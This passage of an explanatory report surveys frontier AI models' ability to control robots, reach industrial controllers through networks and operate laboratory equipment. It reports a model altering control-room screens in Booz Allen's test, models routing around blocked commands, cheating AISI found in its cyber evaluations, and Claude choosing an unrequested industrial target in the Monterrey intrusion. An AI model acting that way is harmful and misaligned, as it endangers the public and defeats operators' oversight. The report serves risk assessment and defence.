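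A VLA only moves robots, so it is not a frontier AI system as defined here, but a frontier system can use one as a tool. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra corrected the target and prepared the grip while the VLA π0.5 handled much of the movement. Together they completed 48% of a selection of tasks.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 contest in which the company randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each team to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other completed six, and it took about half as long on the tasks both teams finished. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors.

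The team with Claude also programmed its robot to travel at one metre per second for five seconds, when the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot charged towards the other team, and an organiser grabbed it and switched it off. This was a human error, since the robot did what it was programmed to do.

Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, could not do the tasks alone, because it got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, reported in June that the newer Claude Opus 4.7 could do most of them. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

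| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The model repeated each task three times, with fairly consistent results, but it never brought the ball back. It could steer the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but it lacked the control to get it there. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, although people could do it with practice using a hand-held controller. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked.

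Opus 4.7 saved mostly programming time. The tasks included reading the robot's camera and recognising a ball, while the manufacturer's software kept the robot balanced. The human times were also easy to beat, since they came from eight beginners on a single day. Comparing the two Claude models is more informative, because in under a year Anthropic's models went from failing to connect to the robot to programming it in minutes.

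Anthropic ran both tests itself, on its own products, and according to the marketing argument it has a reason to publicise impressive results, though its report does include the failure with the ball. In the 2026 test, a researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and decided when it could start the next task. The test is therefore evidence that the model is competent with an unfamiliar machine, but not that it can act on its own.

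### Real arms on real tables

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by connecting them to a real two-armed robot. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. The models tried each task 20 times, with at most 40 movements per attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score, 48.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind.

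That score includes partial progress, so a model that put one of three objects in the safe got 25%. The five strongest models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, but models rarely completed the harder tasks. Many failures were small physical mistakes, such as when one model squeezed the curved cap of the pen and shot it out of reach. In 180 attempts at standing up two fallen bottles, the models raised one bottle in six attempts and never raised both, partly because the researchers had placed the bottles awkwardly far from the arms.

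The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October. This rate cannot last, because one more doubling would bring the score to 97%, and the maximum is 100%. The grading also has a weakness, because GPT-6 Astra graded every attempt from video, including its own, although it did not get the highest score.

A limit of 40 movements penalises slow models. Leet and colleagues describe another study, by Jia and colleagues, in which Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups on similar arms, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. Leet and colleagues also describe a test that researchers stopped after 33 attempts because Astra's unsafe commands had damaged the robot. The damage was accidental, so it is not autonomous physical control, but it suggests that standing near the robot could be dangerous.

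Nguyen and colleagues ran a much larger test on real robots at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. At each site, an evaluator made up a task using whatever was at hand, and two systems attempted it in turn without the evaluator knowing which was which. The test included three frontier models and five VLAs, none of them trained on the particular task. In comparisons between a frontier model and a VLA, the frontier model made more progress in 394 cases, the VLA did in 265, and the two tied in 242.

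The frontier models' lead is less impressive than it sounds, because both kinds of system usually failed. The researchers sorted the tasks into six categories, such as stacking and opening things, and no system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any category. VLAs also do far better with demonstrations, as π0.5 did on the two-armed robot. On the humanoid robot, however, no VLA completed any of the five tasks, even with 100 demonstrations per task.

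### Simulated kitchens, workshops and laboratories

Simulation lets researchers test many more situations without breaking anything. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Embodied Agent Arena, which combines tasks from existing benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the ten models, completing 87 of the 182 manipulation tasks (47.8%), against 80 for Gemini 4 Argon and 76 for Astra. Each model tried each task once, so another run could easily change their order. Astra also completed 80% of a separate set of planning tasks, in which the model chose the steps but did not have to control an arm, so planning seems to be easier for it than controlling the arm.

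RoboWorld, by contrast, is meant to represent paid physical work. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) used American economic data to choose 25 kinds of activity, such as welding, laboratory work and pouring wine. One task is to pour between 135 and 165 millilitres into a glass without spilling any, then put the bottle back on its coaster. Three frontier models each had up to three hours per task. None completed any of the 25 test tasks. On 25 easier tasks, Opus 5.5 did best, completing eight (32%).

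The score of 0% should be interpreted carefully because Aggarwal and Welleck deliberately used their software to produce some tasks that current models could not do. The software checked that every step was physically possible, sometimes by adding an invisible force to help the robot, but it did not require a demonstration of the whole task. A skilled person operating the same simulated robot might also fail some of the tasks. The result shows that realistic work can be far beyond today's models, but it does not show what share of real jobs is that difficult.

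More complicated robots were also harder to control. On the easier tasks, the models succeeded 18% to 35% of the time with fixed arms and at most 20% of the time with arms on a moving base. Only three tasks used humanoids, and the one success was by Opus 5.5, which had to kick a football into a goal. It built its own simulation of the robot, found that it could not keep the robot standing, and designed a kick that struck the ball as the robot fell over.

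In Liu and colleagues' RoboQuest, the robot must find missing information to complete a task, for example by searching a dark kitchen with a lamp or lifting mugs to read the labels underneath. Astra, the best of five models, succeeded in 23.2% of 500 attempts. When the researchers supplied the missing information and tested single skills, such as picking up an object or turning over a cube, the three best models succeeded 72% to 81% of the time.

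The largest cause of these models' failures, at 43% to 46%, was that they never obtained the information they needed. Often they gave up while a drawer or box that they could see was still shut. Imperfect movements can greatly lower the overall score, since six steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 26% of the time, but failed movements caused only 18% to 21% of the failures.

*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified a different obstacle, which was handling equipment. It tested seven frontier models on 35 simulated science experiments, such as finding the concentration of an acid. The models had to choose a method, use a robot arm to handle the equipment and read the instruments through cameras. Opus 5.5 completed 41.4%, but four of the others completed fewer than 9%. When software performed every physical operation for three of the models on five of the experiments,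 their success rates rose from at most 20% to at least 70%.

The two results are consistent if precise contact is the hard part of movement. Most of RoboQuest's skills involve lifting and moving ordinary objects, but even there the models succeeded in only 30% to 60% of the drawer-opening tests. Laboratory equipment requires precise contact more often. Better planning of the arm's path and exact distance measurements changed EmbodiedLab's success rates by at most 10 percentage points.

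### How often models recover from a bad movement

Du and colleagues examined single movements instead of whole tasks. They collected Astra's attempts from 12 benchmarks and had it state the purpose of each movement, such as closing the gripper on a cup. They could then judge each movement separately and see whether Astra later corrected any that failed.

Astra recovered from 38.9% of its failed movements within ten further movements, and from 57.7% by the end of the attempt. Half of its successful attempts included at least one failed movement. It succeeded in 75% of the attempts without a failed movement and in 40% of those with one or two. A robot that drops a cup is much more useful if it tries again, but Astra sometimes carried on with an empty gripper.

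Astra went for the wrong object in only 0.2% of its failed movements. Its most common failure was not grasping the right object. Three in five of those failures happened as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too far to one side or at the wrong depth. When fitting one part into another, Astra recovered from only about a third of its alignment errors, and further attempts helped little.

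Here too, Astra assessed its own work. In a sample of 400 movements, its assessment of whether each had succeeded matched human reviewers' 79% of the time. Agreement rose above 90% after the reviewers rechecked the disputed cases and often changed their answers to match Astra's. These changes may have been correct, but the reviewers had seen Astra's answers by then, so 79% is the more cautious estimate.

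### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Researchers | Setting | What the score counts | Best frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks with two arms | Leet and colleagues | Real | Partial progress within 40 movements | 48.4% |
| RoboColosseum | Nguyen and colleagues | Real | Complete tasks, by category | 13% at most |
| Embodied Agent Arena | Huang and colleagues | Simulated | Complete tasks | 47.8% |
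| EmbodiedLab | Gao and colleagues | Simulated | Complete experiments | 41.4% |
| RoboWorld, easier tasks | Aggarwal and Welleck | Simulated | Complete tasks | 32% |
| RoboQuest | Liu and colleagues | Simulated | Complete tasks | 23.2% |
| RoboWorld, test tasks | Aggarwal and Welleck | Simulated | Complete tasks | 0% |

Astra scored even higher, succeeding in 92.1% of 800 attempts at simulated tasks that depend on memory, according to *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026). A company could accurately quote this figure to impress investors, and a sceptic could just as accurately quote RoboWorld's 0%.

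Much of the difference comes from how hard the tasks are. In RoboColosseum, where people rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10, the systems completed 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 4 or below and 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10. Results also depend on the tools that researchers supply, as EmbodiedLab showed by handling the equipment for the systems. The time allowed matters too, and probably explains much of the gap between Astra's results in Jia's study and its results under the limit of 40 movements.

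Real robots add problems that a simulator may leave out. Arms sag under their own weight, and depth is easy to misjudge from camera images. When a real gripper held the thin wall of a bowl, its sensor gave almost the same reading as when it held nothing, so the better models lifted the bowl to check that they had gripped it. The real and simulated tests used different tasks, so their scores can't be compared to measure how much worse models do on real robots.

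All of these tests reward careful work, so they may understate how easily a model could do damage, because knocking a flask off a bench takes much less skill than filling it to the right line.

### The world does not wait

RoboWorld's simulated physics advances only when the model issues a command. If a glass falls and the model takes a minute to decide how to catch it, the glass hangs in the air until the model acts. In a real kitchen, it would hit the floor in about half a second. The memory tasks on which Astra scored 92.1% also paused while the model computed its next move.

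In a test by the Galbot Team, Astra needed 250 calls, averaging 39.86 seconds each, to control 30 seconds of a simulated robot's locomotion. The simulation was paused during each call, and the run took about two and three-quarter hours of computing. Astra had to choose a movement for every 0.12 seconds of simulated time, so it would have to be about 330 times faster to control the robot in real time.

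A trained VLA such as the one in RoboQuest sends 20 commands a second, or about 800 in the time one call to Astra takes. Someone walking past the robot would cover about 7 centimetres between two VLA commands, but more than 50 metres during a call to Astra. A robot that updates its plan so rarely cannot safely share a room with people unless something faster can stop it.

Delays in other tests were shorter but still long. According to *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), Astra averaged 28 minutes per attempt on one set of simulated tasks, more than ten times as long as trained robot models, though conditions differed. With real robots, an attempt could take about 20 minutes.

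Leet and colleagues measured speed and cost on real robot arms. They counted completed steps, such as putting one object in a safe, and included the time and money spent on failures.

| Model | Minutes per completed step | Cost per completed step | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fastest service | 1.1 | $4.51 | about $245 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | $0.38 | about $5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8.5 | $0.97 | about $7 |

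Argon had the best score but was the slowest of the nine models. It sometimes took so long to choose a movement that a robot arm overheated from holding an awkward position, which ended the attempt. Liu and colleagues spent $21,352 on 2,500 attempts, or about $8.50 each. Claude Fable 5.1 cost about $170 per success, and GPT-6.1 Sol about $16. At these prices a frontier model is a poor replacement for a factory worker, but cost would not prevent a few deliberate movements.

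Slow models can still handle objects that stay still, such as bowls. For anything that moves, a frontier model can leave the fast control to a program or a VLA, as Opus 4.7 did when it programmed the robot dog. It can also help train the VLA. Aggarwal and Welleck had a frontier model write programs that performed two gift-box tasks in simulation, then used recordings of the successful runs to train π0.5, whose success rate rose from 0% to 53%. The programs got every object's exact position from the simulator, which no real robot could do, but π0.5 had only its cameras and joint sensors. A model that needs 40 seconds per decision could therefore help train a controller that reacts in a fraction of a second.

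### The robots available to operate

These skills matter only where there is a robot to use them on. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots at work in 2024. Many are stationary arms that repeat a programmed movement. Humanoids, which are meant for a much wider range of work, are far rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. The number has grown since, but many early buyers were laboratories, universities and entertainment businesses, and factories were mostly still trying them out.

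The robots with the most general-purpose bodies are therefore scarce, and they are also the ones AI models operate worst. Fixed arms are common and easier to control, but a typical factory arm is operated by an industrial controller and has no link to a frontier AI system. Somebody would have to connect the two, or an AI agent would have to reach the controller through the factory's network.

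## Reaching industrial controls through computer networks

Industrial controllers run water pumps, power stations and chemical plants as well as factory robots. An AI agent might reach one through a network, and frontier models are much better at breaking into computers than at physical tasks such as capping a pen. But breaking into a company's computers is usually only the first step in a physical attack, because the attacker must still get past several obstacles between the office network and the machinery.

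### From the office to the valve

At a water treatment works, for example, the office network carries email, invoices and payroll, and connects to the internet. A separate network holds the operational technology, meaning the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. In a well-designed plant, firewalls let very little traffic pass between the two networks. On this second network, supervisory software shows operators the state of the plant and sends their commands to the controllers. The controllers are small, rugged computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off. If the water in a tank falls too low, a controller starts a pump.

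Plants where a fault could kill somebody usually also have an independent safety system. It has its own sensors and controllers, and is used only to shut equipment down when a pressure or temperature passes a set limit. Some protection works without a computer, such as a spring-loaded relief valve that opens when the pressure is high enough, whatever the software commands. Human operators also watch the plant and can often close a valve by hand.

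An intruder who wants a particular physical effect must therefore get into the office network, cross into the operational one, reach the right controller, know what change to make, and make it without the safety system or the operators stopping it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder has a 50% chance of passing each of these five stages they reach. The chance of passing all five is about 3%. If an AI agent raised the chance to 90% at each of the first two stages, which mostly involve ordinary computers, the total would rise to about 10%. Even certain success at those two stages would raise it only to 12.5%.

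At some sites, an intruder has fewer stages to get through. A small utility may connect a controller directly to the internet so that an engineer can check it from home, which lets an intruder reach it without going through the office network.

The hardest stage may be knowing what change to make. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but that few attackers understand the machinery well enough to break it. One attacker, through knowledge or luck, destroyed an Israeli food producer's refrigeration compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Whoever wrote ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, was less capable. The program could spread, but its code for altering the water treatment was unfinished, and a mistake made the program delete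 itself before that code could run.

Frontier models may lower this barrier because they were trained on a great deal of engineering text. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at Gartner, worries that anyone determined enough can now use AI to learn about control systems from public manuals and drawings, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. But a model that can explain how refrigeration works may have no information about how engineers laid out the pipes at a particular food factory.

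### What physical attacks have taken so far

People have carried out physical attacks through computer networks for well over a decade. The best-known ones took a lot of work.

| Attack | Effort | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Five to ten core developers for about six months, by the security company Symantec's estimate, plus testers and managers | Probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges used to enrich uranium |
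| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | At least six months inside the power companies' networks | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Malware written specifically for electricity grids | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Probably about three years inside a petrochemical company's networks | The plant shut down safely |

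Most researchers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted it. The Ukrainian engineers ended the 2015 blackout by driving to substations and switching the power back on by hand, which shows how much human operators can limit the damage. Triton had the smallest effect but was perhaps the most dangerous, because the intruders targeted the safety system itself. They seem to have triggered the shutdown by mistake. If they had quietly disabled the system, a later fault might have caused an explosion or a gas leak.

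Cyberattacks with physical effects are still uncommon. TechTarget reports that Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells industrial security products, counted 57 worldwide in 2025. If they are rare mainly because they take skilled people months or years, an AI system that did the same work in hours could make them more frequent without inventing anything new.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

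The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this kind of attack safely on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. On a range, the model must complete a long series of steps that depend on one another, unlike in the separate hacking exercises AISI uses to estimate how fast models are improving.

The Last Ones is a range that imitates an office network. It has 32 steps, four sections and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts without login details and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and imitates an attack on an industrial control system.

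| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not completed | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the early Mythos results and also found that it averaged 22 of the 32 office steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the later version's results. AISI ran these tests itself rather than relying on Anthropic, whose restrictions on Mythos some critics had dismissed as a publicity move, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes.

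In the early failures on Cooling Tower, both the early Mythos and GPT-5.5 got stuck on the ordinary computers that come before the industrial controls. AISI therefore warned that Mythos's failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking operational technology.

The later success is more informative because the model got through the whole range, including the controls. But AISI describes both ranges as small, undefended networks where the attacker already has access. In its report on the early Mythos, AISI added that there were no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. It had also told the model to attack, so the ranges measure competence. Independence is a separate question, raised by the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

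Ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate precisely, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. A determined attacker could try again, and three independent attempts with a 30% chance each would succeed at least once about 66% of the time. In a real plant, though, the first failure might alert the staff, who could disconnect the network before a second attempt.

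The scores may be too low, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit. They may also be too high, because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and any cheating it missed would inflate the results.

### Newer models on a stronger network

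As of 25 November, AISI's list of posts included no newer result on Cooling Tower. AISI had, however, been building harder office ranges. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's network had much stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI hadn't deliberately left a way to break into it.

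GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the cyber range.

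AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Some of the usual Windows defences were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details, so the result is poor evidence about whether they could have got in from outside.

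Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

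Zero Energy provides evidence only about the early stages of a physical attack, because it contains no pumps or controllers. In those stages, the newest models seem to be far better than those from the spring. Measuring how well they would do in the later stages requires tests with industrial equipment.

### Tests with industrial equipment

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American defence and technology contractor, published such a test on 6 October. Its laboratory in Virginia imitated a factory, with office and production networks, real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. The staff gave the models the boundaries of the network and some general directions, but no engineering documents. The models met all eight of the company's objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model started at the edge of the network and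 was acting among the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took control and moved it.

One model also changed what the control-room screens displayed, which is worrying because it could hide faults that operators need to correct. Some defences held, at least for a while. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often found another way when blocked.

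The models in this test were competent and had access by the end, but they were not independent. Booz Allen chose the objectives, and a person had to approve every use of a security flaw and every action with a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). Moving an arm under control is also easier than causing a chosen fault in a chemical process while a safety system and experienced operators try to prevent it.

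Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells products such as Vellox Labs Guile, which is designed to lure attacking AI agents away from real systems, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. The company says that its methods cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in its own tests. It did not name the two models it used in the factory test, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. Still, the movement of a real arm is harder to exaggerate than a forecast, and AISI's result on Cooling Tower is consistent with Booz Allen's.

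Frenos, another security company, tested whether models could plan attacks on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans 89.5% to 92.9% of the time, while the best publicly downloadable model did so 36.2% of the time. Frenos supplied the information about the targets and acknowledged that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. A plan that assumes such access is of little use to an attacker who lacks it. Frenos also said that its study did not show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

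Defenders can use the same skills. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They built software that let the model act on the network, then described in plain language the attack they wanted. When one of their tools failed, Claude found another way to do the job. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate that Claude reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks.

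That figure is only an estimate, and the laboratory was working with Anthropic on the project. Even a much smaller time saving would help defenders, who learn most by repeating an attack after changing something. A utility that could run such an exercise only once a year might instead run one after every important change to its network. Attackers can save the same amount of time, but they usually lack a detailed simulation of the plant to practise on.

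### The intrusion in Monterrey

The best-documented real case took place in January 2026 at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown attacker broke into its office network during a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. Researchers at Gambit Security later recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. Dragos, an industrial security company, helped analyse more than 350 of them, most of which were malicious programs written by AI.

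The attacker told Claude to gather information about the utility's office network. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* says that Claude found a server linking the office to the industrial systems, identified it as important and looked for a way in, though nobody had asked it to find industrial equipment. The attacker had shown no real knowledge of such systems. Claude then tried to log in to the server and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the utility's control systems.

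Claude showed some initiative here, but very little independence. It chose a target that the attacker hadn't mentioned, but the attacker had asked it to explore the network and find what was valuable. The case is better evidence that AI can supply knowledge a human attacker lacks. Claude identified the link to the industrial systems within hours of entering the office network, which Dragos says usually takes people considerably longer.

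Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so it could profit from alarm. Yet it wrote that it had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that current models offered no new abilities specific to industrial systems. Those statements are more credible because they make its products seem less urgent. Dragos also advised that firewalls and other preventive measures are becoming less sufficient, and that customers need to monitor their industrial networks as well. That advice may be good, but it calls for more caution because Dragos sells monitoring.

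The intrusion also happened before the release of the models that did best on AISI's ranges, so a newer model might have got further. It would still have had to pass the later stages, and a stronger password or a disconnected server can stop even a skilled intruder.

### Whether an AI-run intrusion has changed anything physical

Attackers now use AI to write tools that target industrial controllers. In August 2026 American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, warned of such a campaign against energy, water and agricultural sites. They called it "an active threat" and said AI had greatly reduced the skill and time needed to write the tools, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. They advised disconnecting controllers from the internet. In this campaign AI helped people prepare an attack, which is different from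 running one on its own.

Hacking has also continued to cause physical damage. In the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security reported that, as of 13 October, nobody had publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. The Straits Times reported in December that AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but mentioned no physical effects.

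None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an AI-run intrusion changing a physical process outside a laboratory. The Monterrey incident came closest, but it got no further than a login page, and a person was in charge of it.

The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that none has happened. A pump's controller may record a stop command, but the record won't show whether a person or a model composed it. Investigators learned how much Claude had done in Monterrey only because they obtained the attacker's own files, which is rare. They could easily miss a single AI-run attack on a small utility, but if such attacks were common, somebody would probably have found similar files by now.

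## Physical control that people hand to AI systems

An AI agent can control a pumping station without breaking in if the operator connects it to the pumps. An agent that can run equipment saves operators work, so they have an ordinary reason to connect it. How much control they give away depends on what they connect, who can stop the agent and how much it may do before anybody checks.

### Advice, approval and action without approval

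With advice, the AI system recommends something and a person does it. With approved action, the system prepares a command, but a person must approve it before it runs. With unapproved action, the system sends the command itself, and people can at most watch and intervene. A household agent might suggest 19 degrees and leave a resident to turn the dial, ask permission to set the thermostat to 19, or set it without asking.

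An agent that acts without approval may still be following its instructions. If it were told to choose any temperature between 17 and 21 degrees, it would act independently only if it went beyond that, for example by choosing 25 or switching on the oven. But residents who let an agent act without approval have already given it access, so it would face one less obstacle if it did depart from its instructions.

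Approval can also become a formality. Suppose an agent in a control room makes 200 recommendations a day and 99.5% of them are right, so it makes one mistake a day. If the operator examines one recommendation in ten and clicks "yes" on the rest, nine mistakes in ten will go through. The plant is then running almost without human review, even though the company's rules still describe its actions as approved.

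### Older controllers that already act alone

Machines have long controlled physical equipment without a person approving each action. Automatic controllers adjust power stations every few seconds to keep a grid's frequency steady, and Waymo's software drives paying passengers. In 2016 software from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began recommending settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and staff carried them out. By 2018 Google let the software set the equipment directly, without staff approving each change, as DeepMind described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). The software chose new settings every five minutes, other software checked them against safety limits, and operators could take back control at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%.

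None of these controllers is a frontier AI system. The cooling software could choose only cooling settings, so engineers could limit everything it did. Setting such limits is much harder for a general-purpose model, which can write a program or send an email as easily as change a temperature. The long record of automatic control is good evidence that people will delegate physical tasks to well-tested machines, but very weak evidence about whether a frontier model could do the same tasks safely.

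### A laboratory that GPT-5 directed

The most detailed account of a frontier model directing physical work comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston for six months. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells.

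GPT-5 designed plates of 78 recipes, with four copies of each recipe. The machines mixed and incubated the reactions, measured the protein and returned the results, which GPT-5 used to design the next round. People did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests.

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing recipes and interpreting results | GPT-5 |
| Checking that a design was valid | Software with fixed rules |
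| Writing the machines' procedures | Ginkgo staff |
| Mixing, incubating and measuring | Laboratory machines |
| Preparing, loading and removing materials | Mostly people |
| Improving the DNA and the bacterial extract | People |

Recipes did not need individual approval. In two of the six rounds, the researchers picked at random from the designs that had passed the software's check. The system therefore acted without approval, but within narrow limits, and staff could stop it by not loading the next plates.

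The best recipe made a gram of a standard fluorescent protein for $422, 40% less than the $698 for the best published method. It is unclear how much of that saving was due to GPT-5. The largest improvement came in the round when the researchers gave it internet access and a paper describing the rival method, but they had also just improved the DNA and the extract. The $422 figure came from reactions in small tubes, which staff tested by hand. When the researchers tried one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins, only six were plentiful enough to see on a standard laboratory gel. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the limitations "significant", but OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) said that frontier models could now propose experiments and "run them at scale".

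Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients, which overfilled the wells. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with nothing but two sugars. This 0.4% error rate counts only designs that had passed the software check. The researchers had asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because they expected some to fail. The low rate therefore reflects both the model and the checking software, and an operator can't use it to predict how often designs would be flawed without the check.

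### Making equipment easier to connect

Ginkgo's laboratory was unusually well prepared for this. Most laboratories own instruments from several manufacturers that can't exchange data, and specialists can take months to connect them. In August 2026 Anthropic began sharing software to address this problem with selected laboratories and manufacturers, according to Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026). The software, described in Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, gives an AI agent simple commands for each device, such as reading or setting a temperature, along with the device's safety limits. Anthropic says connecting equipment this way takes hours or minutes.

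QuEra, which builds quantum computers, used the standard to let an agent develop a controller for its lasers. The controller restored a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one type of experiment about three times faster. At the biotechnology company Genentech, however, Claude treated errors caused by foam in the samples as software bugs, and researchers had to correct it. Anthropic concedes that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

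Anthropic and its partners chose to publish these early results, so the results are poor evidence of how often such projects fail. The standard matters more for access, because linking a factory arm to a frontier AI system has been tedious and is getting easier. Universal Robots, which makes robotic arms, plans to support the standard, and Anthropic intends to release it for anyone to use. A company that wanted customers would build such a standard, and so might one that feared AI in the physical world and wanted safety limits to come with the connection.

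### Official advice to plants and utilities

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* advises owners of water works and power stations, where a mistake can do serious harm, on how far to trust AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the guidance with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and seven other agencies, and NSA (2025) announced it on 3 December.

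The agencies separate passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences the equipment. They warn that with active AI, a problem can grow before operators notice it. They advise owners to limit active control unless a person is involved, and to make sure the plant can return to ordinary automation or manual operation. They also say that large language models, the type of AI behind systems such as Claude and GPT-5, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

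The agencies say the AI closest to the machinery is usually a small predictive model, which might detect a failing bearing. Companies typically use language models in their business offices, sometimes on data from the plant. The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving it a lasting connection back in. A model set up this way can't open a valve, though it can still give very bad advice.

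Equipment makers are weakening this separation. The agencies note that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. An owner could therefore connect AI to a plant by replacing an old device, without deciding to hand over control. The agencies tell owners to insist on being able to turn such features off. They also worry that staff who rely on AI will forget how to run a plant by hand. Ukrainian engineers used manual control to end the 2015 blackout.

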